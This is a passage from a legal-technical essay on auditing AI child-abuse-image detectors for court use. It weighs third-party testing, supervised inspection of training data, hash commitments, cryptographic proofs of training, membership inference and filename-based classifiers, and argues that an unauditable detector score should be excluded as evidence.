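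A similar test would suit the paddling pool case. The tester could run the March 2025 version on real CSAM and on innocent pool pictures chosen by the defence, and report how many of each scored 0.97 or more. This would give the detection rate that the defence expert could not measure. It would not reveal what the detector had learned from. Before the test, the tester should compare hashes of the test and training images, because both may have come from the same police seizures.

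Both sides would have to trust the tester's labels and would need proof that the vendor had submitted the version that scored the upload. NIST's check for identical output shows that a program behaves the same on two machines, but it doesn't show that the program is the one named in a log.

This kind of testing is well established for face recognition but has barely begun for CSAM detectors. In 2018 a group working with Brazil's Federal Police described a labelled set of about 2,000 images on which the police could run outside researchers' programs. The set is useful for research but small for estimating rare errors. An American defendant has no comparable body to ask, and the new British testing scheme in section 111 covers image generators rather than detectors.

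### Inspecting the training data where it is

To learn what the detector was trained on, the expert has to either inspect the images where they are held or send questions to the people who hold them. In a supervised inspection, she works at the police laboratory, hotline or company that has the training data, and leaves with notes and totals but no images.

In the paddling pool case, she would do best to ask the staff to find every training image of a child in a pool or bath and count the labels. If 290 of 300 such images are labeled "CSAM", the detector may have learned to treat water and bare skin alone as suspicious. She could then pick 50 of the 300 at random and have a reviewer judge the images again without seeing the original labels. These checks would answer the lawyer's question about training better than any outside test could.

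The defence has to trust the host to produce the complete training set for this version of the detector. If the defence's expert is not allowed to look at the images, she also has to trust the staff's counts. Her questions will also reveal the defence's theory to the host, which is awkward when the host is a police laboratory. A judge could require the host to assign staff who have no contact with the prosecutors.

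She would need the detector itself in the inspection room. A vendor might object that the detector's weights contain the illegal images in another form, and this objection has some basis. Mai and colleagues note that US Justice Department guidance treats data that someone can convert into an image as CSAM, and they ask whether an image generator's weights could count. But they also cite an experiment that tried 350,000 of an image generator's most duplicated training pictures and recovered only 109 near copies. A detector outputs a few scores rather than pictures, so recovering an image from it should be even harder.

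Defence experts have examined seized drives under section 3509(m) for twenty years, so courts know how to run a supervised examination room. No one seems to have used such a room to examine a detector's training data, at least in published decisions. The Polish researchers' isolated server shows that this is technically manageable.

### A list of hashes fixed in advance

Inspection in 2026 raises the suspicion that somebody has tidied up the training data since 2025. A developer could prevent this by fixing a list of hashes when it trains each version. For every training image, it hashes the file together with its label. Because the full list is too sensitive to publish, the developer publishes only a summary:

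1. It sorts the hashes and joins them in pairs.
2. It hashes each pair, then pairs up the results and hashes those, until a single hash remains.
3. It publishes that last hash, called the root, with a date.

Changing one label would change the root. The developer can show that an image was on the list by revealing the few hashes that connect it to the root, about 18 for a list of 200,000 images. It can show that an image was not on the list by revealing the two neighbouring entries that the image's hash would have fallen between.

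The list would be of limited use in the paddling pool case. The log contains only a label and a score, and without the deleted file or its hash, nobody can check whether the file is on the list. The list could only show that the images the expert inspects in 2026 are the ones the developer listed in 2025. The defence would still have to trust that the developer trained on all of the listed images and nothing else.

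The mathematics is decades old, and web browsers use the same structure to check public records of website certificates. In 2021 Apple planned to publish a root for the list of known CSAM images that its phones would look for, so that users could check that everybody had the same list, but it abandoned the project the next year. That list was for matching images, and no developer appears to have published a root for a CSAM detector's training data.

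### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Here the developer would prove that a stated training procedure, applied to the images the published root commits to, produces the weights in the March 2025 version. The defence could check the proof on a laptop without receiving any of the images, and would no longer have to take the developer's word about which images were used in training.

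The time needed to produce the proof is still a serious obstacle. Kaizen, a system described in 2024, reportedly took about 15 minutes per training step on a network with 10 million weights, using 16 images per step. At that speed, a single pass through the Polish team's 7,688 images would take about five days, and training needs many passes. The team's preferred network is also probably about five times larger than Kaizen's test network, judging by its file size. Checking Kaizen's proof took a fraction of a second.

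In proof of learning, which takes less computation, the developer saves the model's weights at intervals during training. An auditor picks a few intervals at random, repeats the training for each and compares the results with the saved weights. Because different processors round numbers differently, the auditor has to accept small discrepancies, and researchers have used that tolerance to forge records of training that never happened. The auditor also needs the training images, so the check would have to take place where somebody may lawfully hold them.

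Both methods are research projects rather than services a lawyer could order. Even a perfect proof would show only that the developer used these images with these labels, and it would still be valid if the labellers had wrongly marked every paddling pool picture as CSAM.

### Trying to detect a training image from outside

If the developer will not answer questions about its data, the expert might try membership inference, a family of tests used to guess from a network's behaviour whether a given file was in its training set. Networks tend to be more confident about images they were trained on. In the simplest version, the expert runs the file through the network and calculates the loss −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the network assigns to the label the file would have had in training. If the loss is below some limit, the expert concludes that the file was in the training set.

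A low loss on a picture does not prove that the network was trained on it, since the network may simply find the picture easy. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, therefore compare the loss with what one would expect from networks trained with the file and from networks trained without it. They also argue that researchers should judge such tests by how many training files they identify while wrongly flagging at most 0.1 percent of files not used in training. Most earlier methods did badly by that standard. Their method identified ten times as many training files, though not necessarily most of them.

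In the paddling pool case, the expert cannot run the test because she has no copy of the deleted picture. She might have other photographs from the same afternoon to test, but Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that these tests often mistake images similar to a training image for the image itself. They imagine an auditor who presents such a result to a judge, and a company that discredits it by showing how often the test is wrong about similar files. A positive result for the other photographs might mean that the deleted picture was in the training data, or only that a similar picture of another family's pool was. It would still be a reason to ask the developer how such pictures in the training data were labelled.

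Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, make a deeper objection, which is that nobody can work out the false positive rate. The relevant rate is the chance that a network trained without this file would still behave as if it had seen it:

false positive rate = P(the test says "trained on it" | the network was trained without it)

Measuring this would require training many networks without the file. Auditors usually test the finished network on other files known to be absent from its training data, which does not measure the false-positive rate for the disputed file. Suppose that networks trained without a certain picture still give it a low loss half the time, by chance, but give a high loss to every other picture outside their training data. An auditor who tested thousands of those other pictures would find no false positives,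 even though the rate for the disputed picture was 50 percent. Files collected later may also differ from the training data in obvious ways, such as the events they mention, so the test may only distinguish old files from new ones.

Zhang and colleagues discuss very large models that are too expensive for outsiders to retrain. A CSAM detector is small enough to retrain many times, but only someone with lawful access to its training images could do so, and that person could look the file up instead. Membership inference is therefore least reliable when the developer will not cooperate, which is when the defence would need it.

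Zhang and colleagues show that an audit can be made reliable if the data's owner adds a randomly chosen marker before training, because this limits the chance of wrongly concluding that the data was used. Suppose a hotline generates 1,000 meaningless patterns, picks one at random and adds it to the images it gives a developer. After training, an auditor ranks all 1,000 patterns by the detector's loss, from lowest to highest. If the detector never saw the chosen pattern, the chance that it ranks first is at most 1 in 1,000. In general, the chance that an unseen marker ranks in the top *k* out of *N* is at most *k* ÷ *N*. This test could show that a developer had used the hotline's images, which would help anyone investigating an overlap between training and test data, but it would not help a defendant whose picture had no marker.

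They also accept a third kind of proof, in which someone makes the model reproduce a substantial part of its training data. If that data is CSAM, a successful demonstration would create an illegal image.

According to Mai and colleagues, existing methods do not consistently reach the very low false positive rates that enforcement would need. They are more hopeful about small add-ons to image generators, which often memorise the few pictures they are trained on. That may help to convict somebody who makes such an add-on, but it is little help in auditing a detector trained on thousands of images.

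### Detectors that never look at the picture

Some detectors avoid illegal training images by learning from text. In *Metadata-Based Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Pereira, Dodhia and colleagues (2020) built one that uses only a file's path (its name and the folders that contain it). People who trade CSAM often use coded words in file and folder names so that others can find it. Because paths are text, researchers can hold a million of them without breaking possession laws.

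The team used 1,010,000 file paths from 55,312 storage devices, supplied by Project VIC, an organisation that supports child exploitation investigators. The program takes the last 300 characters of a path and turns each one into a list of numbers. A small neural network then scores the path based on telling sequences of characters. It can detect parts of words and odd spellings, so it does not depend on a fixed list of forbidden terms.

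The researchers divided the paths into ten parts and tested the network on each part after training it on the other nine. They kept all the paths from each device in the same part so that the network couldn't score well by recognising a folder name it had already seen on the same person's computer. On average its precision was 0.938 and its recall 0.943, which implies it wrongly flagged about 2.5 percent of the innocent paths.

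Only 33,901 of the 292,552 paths that counted as positive led to files labelled as CSAM. Most of the others led to material labelled "child exploitive" or "age difficult", and a few led to animations. A flag therefore means that a path resembles the paths of a broad group of suspicious files, many of which may be legal.

The team also tested the network on harmless paths from the web. At a threshold of 0.5, it wrongly flagged 3 percent of Windows paths and 24 percent of Linux ones. Raising the threshold to 0.85 cut these rates to 0.5 and 2 percent. The paper's summary gives both the 0.5 percent figure and the recall of 0.94, but the researchers did not report recall at the higher threshold and only thought it reasonable to expect it to stay good.

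The network was fairly robust to disguised names. When the researchers replaced 15 percent of the characters in a path at random, recall fell by about 0.07. Changing one letter in each of up to four suspicious words made hardly any difference.

Later work has reported better figures. In 2023 a team from the University of León, which also took part in 4NSEEK, reported an F1 score (a kind of average of precision and recall) of 0.988 for a classifier that reads file names and paths.

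An opponent could audit a detector like this far more easily. A judge could let the opponent's expert read the training paths under an ordinary protective order, which would be needed because some paths may contain people's names. The opponent still could not check the labels, because each label describes a picture she is not allowed to see.

A device can also keep a record of a file's path after the file is deleted. If the phone in the paddling pool case still has a record that the deleted picture was called "IMG_2041.jpg", a path classifier can infer almost nothing from that name. If the name explicitly described abuse, the jury can read it without a neural network. Path classifiers are most useful for deciding which of thousands of devices to search first, and they do little to help prove what one missing picture showed.

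### Should a court exclude a detector that the defence cannot audit?

The argument for excluding the log entry starts with the burden of proof, which Rule 702 puts on the prosecutor. The defendant cannot examine the picture, the training images or the labels. Only the vendor, the hotline and the police can, and they all want the detector to work. The government made the law that shuts out the defendant's expert, and it is also the party offering the score. In Michaud's case, prosecutors lost their evidence because they chose to keep a program secret. It would be strange if prosecutors did better when a statute required the secrecy.

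Nobody has to see the training images to find out how often a detector is wrong. Drivers do not get to inspect the factory that made a breath tester, and courts rely on technicians who check the device with known samples. An authorised laboratory could similarly test the version of a CSAM detector used in the case on real illegal images and on innocent pictures chosen by the defence, then give both sides the totals. A defence expert who spent two weeks looking through the training images would probably learn less about the risk of error, and her viewing them would not benefit the children shown.

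The reply is mostly right about what a fair trial needs. A good third-party test would be enough to admit a score in many cases, provided the laboratory was independent of the vendor and the police, checked its test data for overlap with the training data, and let the defence choose some of the test groups. The defence should also get the small disclosures that don't involve handing over images, such as the labelling rules. If the prosecution offered all this and the defence refused to take part, the argument for excluding the score would be weak.

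But the reply describes a laboratory that American defendants cannot yet use. A judge has to rule on the evidence that exists, and the detector might still fail a good test if one were run. In the paddling pool case, the prosecutor has a score, a vendor's assurances and perhaps a detection rate measured on adult pornography. The judge should exclude the log entry as proof of what the picture showed, although it could still have supported a warrant in 2025.

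To some extent this rewards people who delete files, but the prosecution can still use chat messages, file names, payments and other pictures, and deleting evidence to obstruct an investigation is a crime. The company also had a copy of the picture for a year. If an employee or a police officer with a warrant had opened it in that time, they could have testified to what it showed, and the prosecution would not have needed the score.
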